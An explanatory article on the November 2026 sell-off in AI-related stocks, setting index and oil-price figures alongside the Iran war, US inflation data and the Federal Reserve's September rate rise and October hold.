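# Interest rates, the Federal Reserve and the Iran war in the November 2026 fall in AI stocks

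## What happened to AI stocks in November 2026?

In November 2026 the share prices of companies that profit from the building of artificial intelligence (AI) fell steeply in the United States, Asia and Europe. The fall began on 4 November, the day after the US midterm elections, and was steepest on 5 and 20 November. It came during a war with Iran that had kept oil expensive since February, and within two months after the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates. This timing raises the questions of whether the war and higher interest rates caused the fall and whether peace would reverse it.

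AI stocks are shares of companies whose expected profits depend on AI spending. These companies include chipmakers such as Nvidia, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Micron; the cloud companies that buy the chips; and the suppliers of data centers, the computer warehouses where AI models run. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, are very large cloud companies that can pay for much of their building out of their own profits. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies that rent out AI chips and rely heavily on borrowing.

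### The price record, October to December

Most market reports measure the fall with the Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, with the largest companies weighted most heavily. Technology companies dominate it. The Composite reached its record close of 27,599.79 points on 6 October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). The S&P 500, a broader index of large US companies, set a record the same day at 7,818.93, and Nvidia's market value approached 6 trillion dollars.

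By then, the market's gains depended on fewer companies. On the day of the record, 182 shares in the Composite touched new lows and only 61 touched new highs (The Straits Times, *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings*, 2026).

Prices began falling well before the election. On 16 October the Composite lost 2.15 percent and CoreWeave dropped 12 percent, bringing CoreWeave's five-day loss to about a quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street tumbles as worries about AI trade and high oil prices* (2026). Two of the industry's largest companies followed at the end of the month, with Alphabet losing more than 12 percent on 29 October, its worst day ever, and Intel losing 28.6 percent on 30 October, its worst day since 1974. The Composite ended 30 October at 25,437.00, according to Associated Press' *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June*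 (2026).

The Composite rose 1.44 percent on 4 November, the first day of the November sell-off, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge following midterm elections, oil plunge* (2026). Nvidia and Micron came under pressure, but Microsoft, Amazon and Apple each jumped more than 5 percent and outweighed them. By the same figures, the Composite was at about 25,372 on election day, already 8 percent below its record.

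On 5 November, nearly all AI-related stocks fell. The Composite dropped 5.5 percent to 24,315, Nvidia 9.3 percent and AMD 17.3 percent, according to Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent, its worst day since April 2025. The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks only chip companies, fell 12 percent. Nebius lost 15 percent, while Amazon and Alphabet each lost only 2.2 percent.

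The Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the exchange, fell 6.4 percent that day, and its members together lost 2.5 trillion dollars of market value. The widely quoted 2.5 trillion figure comes from a Reuters report reposted as Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). It covers only the Nasdaq 100 in that one session, not the whole Composite or all of November. The companies did not lose that much cash. Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares in existence, so trading in a small fraction of the shares changes the value of all of them.

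US stocks had recovered most of the previous week's fall by the close on 9 November, according to Associated Press' *US stocks rally and recover most of last week's losses* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026) reported that the Composite stood at 25,136.27 on 13 November. That was 3.4 percent above its level on the evening of 5 November.

The second week was worse than the first. On 19 November more than 90 percent of the companies in the S&P 500 fell, and the Composite closed at 23,879.20, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public for the first time that day and found plenty of buyers, but the market still fell.

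On 20 November the Composite lost another 5.3 percent. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) reports that it closed at 22,617.73 and that Nvidia fell 13.8 percent, its ninth loss in ten sessions. Micron and AMD each lost more than 13 percent, and the semiconductor index lost 10.7 percent. Most companies outside technology rose that day, including the cereal maker General Mills, which gained 3.7 percent. AI-related stocks also fell abroad. SoftBank, the Japanese group and major OpenAI backer, fell 14.5 percent, Samsung Electronics fell 7 percent, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, was down close to 6 percent during trading, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026).

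The Composite fell from 27,599.79 on 6 October to 22,617.73 on 20 November, a loss of 4,982 points, or 18.05 percent. Investors call a fall of at least 10 percent from a recent peak a correction and a fall of 20 percent a bear market, so the Composite was in a correction and about 540 points short of a bear market. The S&P 500, which has a larger share of ordinary businesses, was 11.6 percent below its own record. About 45 percent of the Composite's point loss had occurred by election day, so the fall from 4 November onward was smaller, at roughly 11 percent from the election-day close.

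A rebound began on Monday 23 November, set off by Nvidia's surprise reinstatement of Jensen Huang as chief executive. Huang had resigned suddenly earlier in the month. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) called the rebound a relief rally. According to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026), the S&P 500 gained 5.6 percent that week, its best since April 2025, and the Composite closed the week at 24,129.50.

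The recovery continued into December and then faltered. The Composite reached 24,800.05 on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), and barely moved over the next two sessions. On 4 December it fell 2.37 percent to 24,186.78, and Nvidia fell 7.81 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). At that close, the index had regained a little under a third of the points it lost between its record and 20 November. It was still in a correction, though about 4 percent higher than at the start of the year.

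| Date (2026) | Nasdaq Composite at close | Change on the day | Below the record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 27,599.79 | +0.45% | record | Xinhua |
| 16 October | 26,140.03 | −2.15% | 5.3% | The Straits Times |
| 30 October | 25,437.00 | −2.9% | 7.8% | Associated Press |
| 4 November | 25,736.51 | +1.44% | 6.8% | Xinhua |
| 5 November | 24,315.00 | −5.5% | 11.9% | Associated Press |
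| 13 November | 25,136.27 | −0.91% | 8.9% | Xinhua |
| 19 November | 23,879.20 | −2.3% | 13.5% | ABC News |
| 20 November | 22,617.73 | −5.3% | 18.1% | Troise and Veiga |
| 27 November | 24,129.50 | +2.3% | 12.6% | KSL |
| 1 December | 24,800.05 | +1.31% | 10.1% | Xinhua |
| 4 December | 24,186.78 | −2.37% | 12.4% | Xinhua |

After a fall of 18 percent, an index has to rise 22 percent to regain its old level, because the percentage rise is calculated from a lower starting point.

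### Interest rates, bond yields and basis points

A central bank manages a country's money and tries to keep prices from rising too fast. Its main tool is a very short-term interest rate. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) votes on a range for the federal funds rate, the interest rate banks charge one another for overnight loans. In October 2026 that range was 3.75 to 4 percent. The rate affects other borrowers because a bank that can earn nearly 4 percent overnight, at almost no risk, has little reason to lend to a company or a home buyer for less. Higher rates slow the economy by making borrowing more expensive, and they also push down the prices of stocks and other investments, as the Associated Press explained in *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

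Changes in interest rates are usually small, so traders measure them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A rise of 25 basis points, the Federal Reserve's usual step, would take a rate from 4 percent to 4.25 percent.

Governments and companies sell bonds to borrow money for years at a time. A bond is a loan that can be traded. The buyer lends a sum, receives fixed interest payments, and gets that sum back on a set date. US government bonds are called Treasuries. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond to the end. The ten-year Treasury yield is the benchmark for other long-term rates, including those on mortgages and company debt.

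Yield and price move in opposite directions because the payments are fixed. Take a ten-year bond that sold for 1,000 dollars and pays 50 dollars a year, a yield of 5 percent. Suppose that newly issued bonds start to pay 55 dollars. Nobody will now give 1,000 dollars for the old bond, and its owner has to cut the price to find a buyer. At about 962 dollars the old bond becomes as good a bargain as a new one. The buyer still gets 50 dollars a year, but on a smaller outlay, and also collects a gain of 38 dollars when the government repays the full 1,000. The yield on the old bond has risen to 5.5 percent, and it rose because the price fell. In general the price *P* of a bond that pays *C* dollars a year for *n* years and then repays *F* dollars is linked to its yield *y* by

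$$P = \frac{C}{1+y} + \frac{C}{(1+y)^2} + \dots + \frac{C+F}{(1+y)^n}$$

A larger *y* makes every term on the right smaller, and so goes with a lower price.

Troise and Veiga report that the ten-year Treasury yield fell 11 basis points on 20 November, from 5.04 to 4.93 percent. By the same rule, the price of a ten-year Treasury rose by a little under 1 percent that day, while AI stocks collapsed.

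The Federal Reserve sets the overnight rate, but investors set the ten-year yield through trading. They demand a higher yield when they expect inflation to reduce the value of the bond's fixed payments, or when they expect the overnight rate to rise over the life of the bond. The two rates can therefore differ widely. On 6 October, the day of the stock market's record, the ten-year yield did not fall below 5.28 percent, and the thirty-year Treasury yield was close to levels last seen in 2002, according to Xinhua. The ten-year yield was at least 128 basis points above the top of the Federal Reserve's range.

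### From the war to AI companies

Many investors connected Iran with the price of Nvidia shares before November. Oliver Pursche, of the investment firm Wealthspire Advisors, said in The Straits Times on 6 October that when oil gets cheaper, investors worry less about inflation, yields fall, and stocks rise. The sell-off is supposed to be the same process in reverse. Other explanations include the election victories of candidates who want to slow the building of data centers.

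The chain of events began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Since then, the price of Brent crude, the international benchmark for oil, has swung between roughly 72 and 114 dollars a barrel, the Associated Press reported. Expensive oil leads to general inflation because households pay more for gasoline and higher diesel prices make almost everything else more expensive to ship.

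The Federal Reserve raises its overnight rate to restrain inflation. If bond investors expect more inflation or more rate rises, they sell long-term bonds until the yield is high enough to satisfy them, and they can do so weeks before the FOMC votes.

Higher government bond yields affect AI companies in two ways. They reduce valuations, because investors expect much of the profit from AI to come years from now, and a distant profit is worth less today when safe debt yields more. They also make borrowing more expensive for companies that build data centers with debt. Hyperscalers can soften this second effect by spending their own profits, but neoclouds mostly cannot.

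## How did the Iran war push up oil prices and inflation?

The war raised the price of oil mainly by making oil dangerous to ship. Tankers from the Persian Gulf reach the ocean through the Strait of Hormuz, a channel between Iran and Oman that is 34 kilometers wide at its narrowest point. Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil passed through it.

Losing even part of that supply raises the price sharply. Drivers, airlines and factories cannot quickly switch to something else, so the price rises until some buyers cut back. The United States produces more crude oil than any other country, but Americans pay the higher price too, because US producers can sell to the highest bidder.

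### From the first attacks to the June peace deal

Brent settled at 72.48 dollars a barrel on Friday 27 February. (The settlement price is the exchange's official end-of-day price.) Fear of war had probably raised the price already, since Brent had cost about 63 dollars in early January.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran the next day and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at US bases in the Gulf states. Its Revolutionary Guards warned ships to stay out of the strait, attacked several and laid mines. Tanker traffic soon fell almost to zero. Brent rose to 92.69 dollars by 6 March and 112.19 by 20 March.

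A ceasefire on 8 April brought Brent down 13 percent in one day, to $94.75 a barrel, but it did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Peace talks in Islamabad failed, and on 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports while Iran continued to hold up other Gulf shipping. By the end of April, Brent had reached $126, according to *US War on Iran, Day 240* (Lucas, 2026).

On 17 June President Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war and lift both blockades. Tankers began to move again, and on 24 June Brent settled at 73.74 dollars, just over a dollar above its pre-war price. This drop is good evidence that the war had kept oil expensive that spring, because the price rose when the strait closed and fell when ships returned.

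### The collapse of the deal and the autumn rise

The deal lasted three weeks. Iran struck several merchant ships in early July, the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, and the United States restored its blockade on 14 July. Gnana (2026) reported in *Oil jumps amid fears of prolonged disruption in Strait of Hormuz* that Brent jumped more than 4 percent on 13 July.

For the rest of the summer, oil prices moved with the progress of diplomacy. Brent passed $100 on 23 July, then fell 16 percent in less than a week as US-Iran talks progressed (Cabral, 2026, *Brent oil slides more than 6% as US-Iran talks gain steam*). In late August, a halt to US strikes and talks between Iran and Oman brought oil close to a one-month low (Cabral, 2026, *Oil nears one-month low on 'constructive' Oman-Iran talks*).

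The lull ended in September, the month the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. On 9 September Brent settled above 100 dollars a barrel, its highest close since late May. Iran and the United States had just struck tankers in the biggest wave of attacks on shipping since the war began, according to *Brent settles at over $100 a barrel as Middle East conflict intensifies* (Somasekhar and Mukherjee, 2026). The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls part of Yemen, also began an offensive in September and sent drones and missiles into Saudi Arabia in October. Their attacks threatened a Saudi pipeline to the Red Sea, the main detour around Hormuz.

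October was worse for shipping than any earlier month of the war. Attackers hit 37 vessels in the region, according to Washington Institute data in The Jerusalem Post's *Oil prices rise amid concerns of shipping disruptions*. Trump's camp threatened to renew the attacks on Iran after the 3 November midterm elections. Iran promised to retaliate against oil facilities, undersea cables, data centers and AI facilities in the Gulf. Brent settled at $116.72 on 23 October, its highest since April, as Lucas reported.

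The price stayed near that level for the rest of the month. The Straits Times' *Oil declines as traders parse signs of fresh diplomacy on Iran* (2026) put it close to 115 dollars on 29 October, and The National's *Opec+ holds December oil output targets steady as Iran war disrupts supply* (2026) put it above 117 by the weekend before the election. The Associated Press's range of 72 to 114 dollars for the war is therefore a little too narrow.

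On Monday 2 November Brent fell 7.63 percent after Pezeshkian said that his government had received authority for dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *Brent Futures Drop 7.63% as Iran Signals Ongoing Diplomatic Contacts* (2026). The United States then struck Qeshm, an Iranian island in the strait. By the morning of election day, 3 November, Brent had risen to 106.61 dollars, according to Reuters' *Oil rises as peace prospects dim after US hits Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026). The larger attack that traders feared did not come, and Brent had fallen to 98.29 dollars by 5 November.

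| Date (2026) | State of the war | Brent, dollars a barrel |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Last trading day before the attacks | 72.48 |
| 20 March | Hormuz nearly closed | 112.19 |
| 8 April | Ceasefire | 94.75 |
| 30 April | US blockade of Iranian ports | 126 (peak during trading) |
| 24 June | One week after the peace memorandum | 73.74 |
| 9 September | Largest wave of tanker attacks so far | above 100 |
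| 23 October | Threats of new US attacks | 116.72 |
| 3 November | Strike on Qeshm Island; election day | 106.61 (morning) |
| 5 November | No larger US attack | 98.29 |
| 20 November | Attacks on shipping continue; hopes of a deal | 92.57 |
| 27 November | Houthi strikes on Saudi oil sites | 95.44 |
| 4 December | Iranian threats to Gulf energy sites | 91.37 (afternoon) |

The Brent prices in the last two rows of the table are not quite comparable because they come from different futures contracts, which are agreements to deliver oil in a particular month. News reports switch to the next contract when one expires, so the 27 November price is for January delivery and the 4 December price is for February delivery. Oil for February delivery cost about 90.84 dollars on 27 November, so its price rose slightly over the following week, even though some headlines reported a weekly loss of 5 dollars.

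### Why oil fell in November while the war went on

Brent crude fell just under 19 percent in November, according to AsiaOne's *Oil falls and marks first monthly loss since June* (2026), but that figure compares prices from two different futures contracts. The contract for January delivery fell about 16 percent, from roughly 113 dollars a barrel to 95.66.

The fighting had not eased. Iran kept attacking ships in the strait, and US forces disabled a vessel that tried to run the blockade on 26 November. The Houthis claimed attacks on Ras Tanura, Saudi Arabia's largest refinery and a major export hub, according to AsiaOne's *Oil notches first weekly gain in November on supply fears* (2026).

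Traders had been paying a premium for oil because of the risk that supply would get worse, and this premium can shrink even if no extra oil reaches the market. Trump held off on new strikes after the elections, though he threatened to resume them in 2027 if talks failed, according to The Irish Times' *Oil extends decline on signs of continuing US-Iran diplomacy* (2026). The timing fits this explanation well, since nearly three quarters of the fall in the January contract between 30 October and 20 November had happened by 5 November.

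Hopes of a deal kept the premium low. In mid-November Iran said the path to an agreement was open, even as it attacked Bahrain for the second time in three days, according to The Star's *Iran says path to US deal is open* (2026). Aldo Spanjer, a commodity strategist at the bank BNP Paribas, said in Ship & Bunker's *Third Weekly Loss For Oil Based On Glut Fears* (2026) that as long as the two sides were talking, people thought a deal might be in the making. He did not believe the danger had passed and expected the oil price to rebound.

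Spanjer also pointed to strong exports from the Middle East, which many market reports gave as a main reason for the fall. Exports had risen well above their spring low. The data company Kpler estimated that the region shipped more than 24 million barrels a day in the week ending 18 October, including oil sent through pipelines and other routes around Hormuz. The pre-war figure was 23.3 million.

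But this recovery came before the price fell. Shipments of crude and fuel from the Gulf itself were above 80 percent of their pre-war level in November, slightly lower than in October, according to preliminary data in AsiaOne's *Oil inches up after more than 2% drop* (2026). The recovery helps explain why new attacks on tankers no longer frightened traders much, but it does less to explain why oil became so much cheaper in the first week of November.

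Forecasts of a glut also pushed prices down. AsiaOne's *Oil prices set for second straight weekly drop* (2026) cited signs of a growing world surplus on 13 November, when Brent stood at 95.84 dollars. US producers were pumping almost 14 million barrels a day, and Iraq wanted permission from OPEC, the oil exporters' group, to pump more. But some of the supply was temporary, because the US government was selling oil from its emergency reserve. AsiaOne reported that by late November the reserve had shrunk to 270.5 million barrels, the least since August 1982.

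In early December there was neither a peace deal nor a return to full-scale bombing. On 1 December Trump said Washington no longer saw a need for an agreement with Iran, and Brent crude for February delivery rose 4.81 percent to 94.79 dollars a barrel, according to EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (2026). The head of Iran's armed forces threatened to strike oil terminals and other energy sites around the Gulf if anyone attacked Iran's own. Traders largely ignored the threat, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Hurtles Toward $5 Per Barrel Weekly Loss* (2026), and Brent fell to 91.37 dollars on the afternoon of 4 December.

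At that price, oil still cost about 26 percent more than on the eve of the war but 22 percent less than on 23 October. The worst days for AI stocks therefore came while oil prices were falling.

### How expensive oil becomes inflation

Consumers feel higher oil prices most directly at the gas station. A barrel holds 42 gallons, so a 10-dollar rise in the price of a barrel adds about 24 cents to the cost of a gallon of crude. Regular gasoline in the United States averaged 3.98 dollars a gallon on 10 November, down from 4.37 a month earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Rises 0.4% in October as Average Gas Drops Below $4* (2026). The November price was still about a dollar higher than before the war.

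The higher price of crude oil accounts for less than half of that extra dollar. On 10 November, Brent was about 19 dollars a barrel above its pre-war price, or about 45 cents a gallon. The rest is probably due to higher refining margins and to gas stations being slow to cut their prices when oil gets cheaper. A fall in oil prices takes weeks to reach drivers in full.

Diesel, which affects the cost of shipping almost everything, became even scarcer than crude oil during the war. Traders measure this scarcity with the crack spread, the gap between the price of a barrel of fuel and that of the crude oil it is made from. For diesel, the gap reached almost 120 dollars a barrel in September, or nearly 2.90 dollars a gallon, and was still around 63 dollars a barrel in early December, according to Ship & Bunker.

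Shops pass on part of the higher shipping costs over the following months, and airlines pass on the cost of jet fuel in their fares. Food prices can take even longer to rise. Up to 30 percent of internationally traded fertilizer normally passes through Hormuz, and a farmer who buys expensive fertilizer in spring sells the crop in autumn or later.

A jump in the oil price raises the general level of prices once, but inflation can continue after oil stops rising if people expect it to. Workers who expect further price increases ask for bigger raises, and companies that expect higher costs raise their own prices in advance. Central banks watch for this during an oil shock, even though higher interest rates don't increase the supply of oil.

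### US inflation with and without energy

The consumer price index, the main measure of US inflation, tracks what city households pay for a fixed range of goods and services. In February, the month before the war could affect prices, the index was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). Inflation was already above the Federal Reserve's goal of 2 percent.

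The war pushed inflation up quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the 12-month rate at 3.3 percent for March, when gasoline prices rose 21.2 percent in one month. The rate reached 3.8 percent in April and, according to the bureau, 4.2 percent in May. Cheaper oil after the June deal eased inflation somewhat, and the rate for September was 3.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026). A separate index that the Commerce Department compiles from consumer spending showed inflation of 3.6 percent for the same month.

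There is no 12-month inflation rate for October 2026 because the government shutdown stopped the collection of prices in October 2025, leaving nothing to compare with (Cameron, 2026, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*). The latest release gives only the change from September to October, a rise of 0.4 percent, compared with the 0.3 percent economists had expected.

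Core inflation leaves out food and energy because their prices swing so much. It was 3 percent in September 2025 and 2.6 percent that November, according to the website US Inflation Calculator. In March 2026, a month into the war, it was still 2.6 percent. It rose to 2.8 percent in April, when energy prices were 17.9 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Wichita Liberty's *Consumer Price Index* (2026). Energy therefore accounted for almost all of the early surge in inflation.

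The share that comes from energy can be estimated for every month of the war. The contribution of any item to inflation is roughly its weight in household spending multiplied by the change in its price:

$$\text{contribution} \approx \text{weight} \times \text{price change}$$

Energy made up 7.6 percent of the index in September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and energy prices rose 0.7 percent in October. Multiplying the two shows that energy contributed 0.05 percentage points, about an eighth of October's inflation. The table repeats the calculation for the earlier months, adjusting energy's share of the index for later changes in energy prices.

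| Month (2026) | All consumer prices, change on the month (%) | Energy prices, change on the month (%) | Energy's contribution (points) | Everything else (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | +0.9 | +10.9 | +0.72 | +0.18 |
| April | +0.6 | +3.8 | +0.28 | +0.32 |
| May | +0.5 | +3.9 | +0.29 | +0.21 |
| June | −0.4 | −5.7 | −0.44 | +0.04 |
| July | +0.1 | −1.5 | −0.11 | +0.21 |
| August | +0.4 | +2.1 | +0.15 | +0.25 |
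| September | +0.6 | +5.2 | +0.38 | +0.22 |
| October | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.05 | +0.35 |

The official figures are rounded to a tenth of a percent, so the last column could be off by about 0.05 points in any month. The estimates agree well with statements from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For April, for example, the bureau attributed over 40 percent of the monthly rise to energy, and the table implies 46 percent.

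Consumer prices rose about 3.1 percent in total between February and October. Energy contributed roughly 1.3 points of that. Everything else contributed about 1.8 points in eight months, a pace of 2.7 percent a year, which is close to the core inflation of 2.6 percent before the war and in its first month. On this estimate, the war added energy inflation to an inflation problem the United States already had.

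Gasoline accounts for most of that extra inflation. It cost 37.4 percent more in October than a year earlier, which added about 1.1 percentage points to annual inflation. Without that increase, September's 3.7 percent inflation would have been closer to 2.6 percent.

Oil alone seems to explain less of the inflation in recent months. Energy accounted for more than half of September's inflation but very little of October's, when prices excluding energy rose about as fast as in any month of the war. Housing costs accounted for over 30 percent of the October increase. Core prices rose 0.3 percent in each month from August to October, an annual rate of about 3.7 percent.

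Some of this core inflation may be an indirect effect of the war. Airline fares rose 2.7 percent in August and another 1.2 percent in September, as expected when jet fuel is expensive. But hospital services, car insurance and recreation use little fuel, and their prices also rose quickly in October, by 0.7 or 0.8 percent each. The price figures do not show how much of the core increase came from oil, because they record what businesses charge and not which of their costs rose. The estimate of two fifths includes only the energy that households buy themselves, so the war's full share is probably somewhat larger.

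The fall in oil prices had barely shown up in the official inflation figures by early December. Gasoline prices fell 0.7 percent from September to October, but they normally fall by more at that time of year, so they rose 1 percent after seasonal adjustment. Brent averaged well below its October level in November, but the first figures to cover that month were not due until 10 December. Even if energy prices then stayed level, the 12-month inflation rate would fall by about 0.7 percentage points in March 2027, when the jump of March 2026 would drop out of the comparison.

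## Why did the Federal Reserve raise rates in September and hold in October?

US law directs the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and as much employment as the economy can sustain. The FOMC considers prices stable when the Commerce Department's price index rises about 2 percent a year.

The central bank can usually serve both goals with one tool, the overnight interest rate. In a boom, prices rise quickly and almost everyone who wants a job has one, so the bank can raise rates without much risk to employment. In a recession, unemployment is high and inflation is usually low, so it can cut rates.

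### Why an oil shock is hard for a central bank

An oil shock puts the two goals in conflict. It raises prices, which is a reason to raise interest rates, but it also weakens spending, which is a reason to lower them. When gasoline goes up by a dollar a gallon, a household that buys 50 gallons a month has 50 dollars less to spend in shops and restaurants. Those businesses then sell less and hire fewer people. A higher interest rate would reduce their sales further.

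The choice is harder because rate increases take many months to slow spending, while a single jump in the oil price drops out of the 12-month inflation rate after a year. A central bank that reacts to the jump may slow the economy just as inflation is about to fall anyway.

For these reasons, central banks traditionally "look through" oil shocks, meaning they leave rates alone and wait. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, called this the conventional view on 1 October (Saphir, 2026, *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*). She said that higher rates cannot affect oil prices or a war, but can reduce employment and output. She added that the best response might now be different, because supply shocks had become more frequent and their effects had lasted surprisingly long.

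The Federal Reserve can safely leave rates alone after a price shock only if people expect inflation to come back down. In *Statement on My FOMC Dissent* (Kashkari, 2026), Neel Kashkari, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, listed the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, the trade war and the Iran conflict as recent shocks. Each could have been temporary, but together they helped keep inflation above 2 percent for more than five years. After that long, workers and shopkeepers have less reason to expect inflation to come back down after the next jump in prices.

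An oil shock usually raises prices and weakens spending, but in 2026 spending in the United States stayed strong as prices rose. The country exports oil and fuel, so some of the extra money buyers paid went to American producers. Energy exports reached a record in the second quarter, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026), and the construction of AI data centers kept business investment growing quickly. Unemployment fell to 4.1 percent in July and August, 0.3 percentage points below its average in the second half of 2025. A rate increase therefore threatened employment less than it would have in a typical oil shock.

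### How the committee came to raise rates in September

The seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Federal Reserve banks all take part in the FOMC's debates, but only twelve of these nineteen officials vote at each meeting.

Federal Reserve officials disagreed in June, when Kevin Warsh led his first meeting as chair. Some saw continuing price pressure from the AI buildout, while others were more confident that cheaper energy would reduce inflation, according to Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026). The second view depended heavily on the peace with Iran, which collapsed in early July. Oil prices were higher again by the next meeting, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, July 28–29, 2026* (2026).

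The committee still voted 9 to 3 in July to keep the range at 3.5 to 3.75 percent, according to Quartz (2026). Kashkari, Beth Hammack of the Cleveland Fed and Lorie Logan of the Dallas Fed wanted a quarter-point increase. Kashkari argued that interest rates had a role in dealing with "a series of successive supply shocks", and Hammack was "not confident" that inflation would return to 2 percent on its own, according to Axios' *Fed rates dissenters make their case for higher rates* (2026).

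Cook voted with the majority in July to give recent economic trends more time to play out (Campbell, *Fed's Cook ready to hike rates 'if necessary'*, 2026). In a speech in Alaska a week later, she promised to support a rate increase if inflation did not start to ease (The Standard, *Fed's Cook ready to raise rates if inflation doesn't start easing*, 2026).

Inflation did not ease in August, and on 16 September all twelve Fed voters voted to raise rates by 25 basis points, to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent. It was the first increase since July 2023 (Rogers, 2026, *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*). Saphir reported that the stated aim was a "timelier" return to 2 percent inflation.

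The Federal Reserve's staff estimated before the vote that consumer prices had risen 3.8 percent in the year to August, or 3.4 percent without food and energy. (A change in how the Commerce Department calculates the price index was about to lower both estimates by 0.2 percentage points.) The staff attributed most of the rise in inflation over the past year to earlier tariff increases, higher energy and other costs resulting from geopolitical events, and the AI buildout, which had made technology goods more expensive.

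The war was therefore only one of the reasons for the September increase, and AI companies' spending was another. Data centers compete with other buyers for computer parts. Hammack said in October that this demand was also raising costs in aviation, electricity production and construction, according to Reuters' *Fed's Hammack backs restrictive policy, says better if it comes 'relatively quickly'* (2026).

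Wages showed little sign of driving inflation in September. Average hourly earnings had risen 3.1 percent in a year, less than prices and more slowly than a year earlier. Investors and the public still expected inflation to return to about 2 percent in the long run, according to the Federal Reserve's September minutes. The strongest reason to raise rates was therefore to keep those expectations from rising.

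### The decision of 28 October

Six weeks later the committee left the range at 3.75 to 4 percent. Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026) gives the vote as 10 to 2, with Cook and Hammack preferring a quarter-point increase. The committee described economic growth as "strong", up from "solid" in September, and inflation as "elevated". It wanted more information before deciding what rate would bring inflation back to 2 percent in a timely way.

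| Meeting (2026) | Federal funds range afterwards | Vote | Members who voted for a quarter-point increase instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28–29 July | 3.5 to 3.75 percent | 9–3 | Hammack, Kashkari, Logan |
| 15–16 September | 3.75 to 4 percent | 12–0 | None (the committee raised the rate) |
| 27–28 October | 3.75 to 4 percent | 10–2 | Cook, Hammack |

Kashkari and Logan, who had wanted to raise rates in July, voted to hold them in October. By then, officials disagreed mostly about how fast to raise rates.

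Cook's dissent was her first since she joined the Federal Reserve in 2022. Governors usually vote with the chair, and a governor and a regional president had not dissented on the same side since October 1992, according to *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026). Laura Ullrich, an economist at the jobs site Indeed who used to work at the Richmond Fed, told Gioino that Cook's vote was more surprising than Hammack's.

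Warsh described a strong economy to reporters that afternoon (Warsh 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*). He said new figures had raised estimated growth in the first half of the year from 1.8 to 2.4 percent, and growth had probably been faster in the third quarter. Consumer spending was likely growing at more than 3 percent and business investment at about a double-digit pace. Unemployment was lower than a year earlier, and new claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest level in generations.

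Employment was in good shape, so the officials spent most of the meeting on inflation, which had been above target for nearly six years. Warsh said energy prices had risen again in recent weeks. He said the committee's job was to stop price increases in some sectors from spreading across the economy and to keep the public's inflation expectations steady. This is a limited form of looking through an oil shock, in which the central bank accepts higher energy prices but tries to stop them from raising other prices.

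Financial conditions, or how easily and cheaply households and companies can raise money, had tightened for some borrowers since September, as the committee intended. They were also tighter overall, but Warsh was "unwilling and unable to call them tight".

Warsh said the officials had also discussed "fast-moving changes in technology" and the markets, which had shown "bouts of volatility and shifting correlations". Volatility means large price swings, and correlations shift when investments that used to rise and fall together stop doing so. He said the swings had not surprised the committee. He gave no examples, but technology stocks had dropped sharply in mid-October.

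Investors had become "somewhat more discerning" about where they put their money. A week before the November sell-off, Federal Reserve chair Warsh saw this as a healthy result of higher rates and one of the changes that would help growth last longer. This did not mean he wanted a crash, but it gave shareholders little reason to expect the Fed to cut rates after an ordinary fall in prices.

Warsh said high-tech companies were leading a rise in investment that had reached a historically high share of the economy. Such investment can push inflation up or down. Building a data center immediately adds to demand for chips, electricity and labor, but the center can make other businesses more productive only after it opens. Cook expected AI to raise productivity in the long run but worried about how long that would take, Saphir reported.

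### President Trump and Lisa Cook

President Trump wanted lower rates and often claimed that governors appointed by Joe Biden were blocking cuts for political reasons, according to *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* (Irwin, 2026). The September vote is hard to reconcile with that claim, because Warsh, Trump's choice as chair, was among the twelve officials who voted for the increase.

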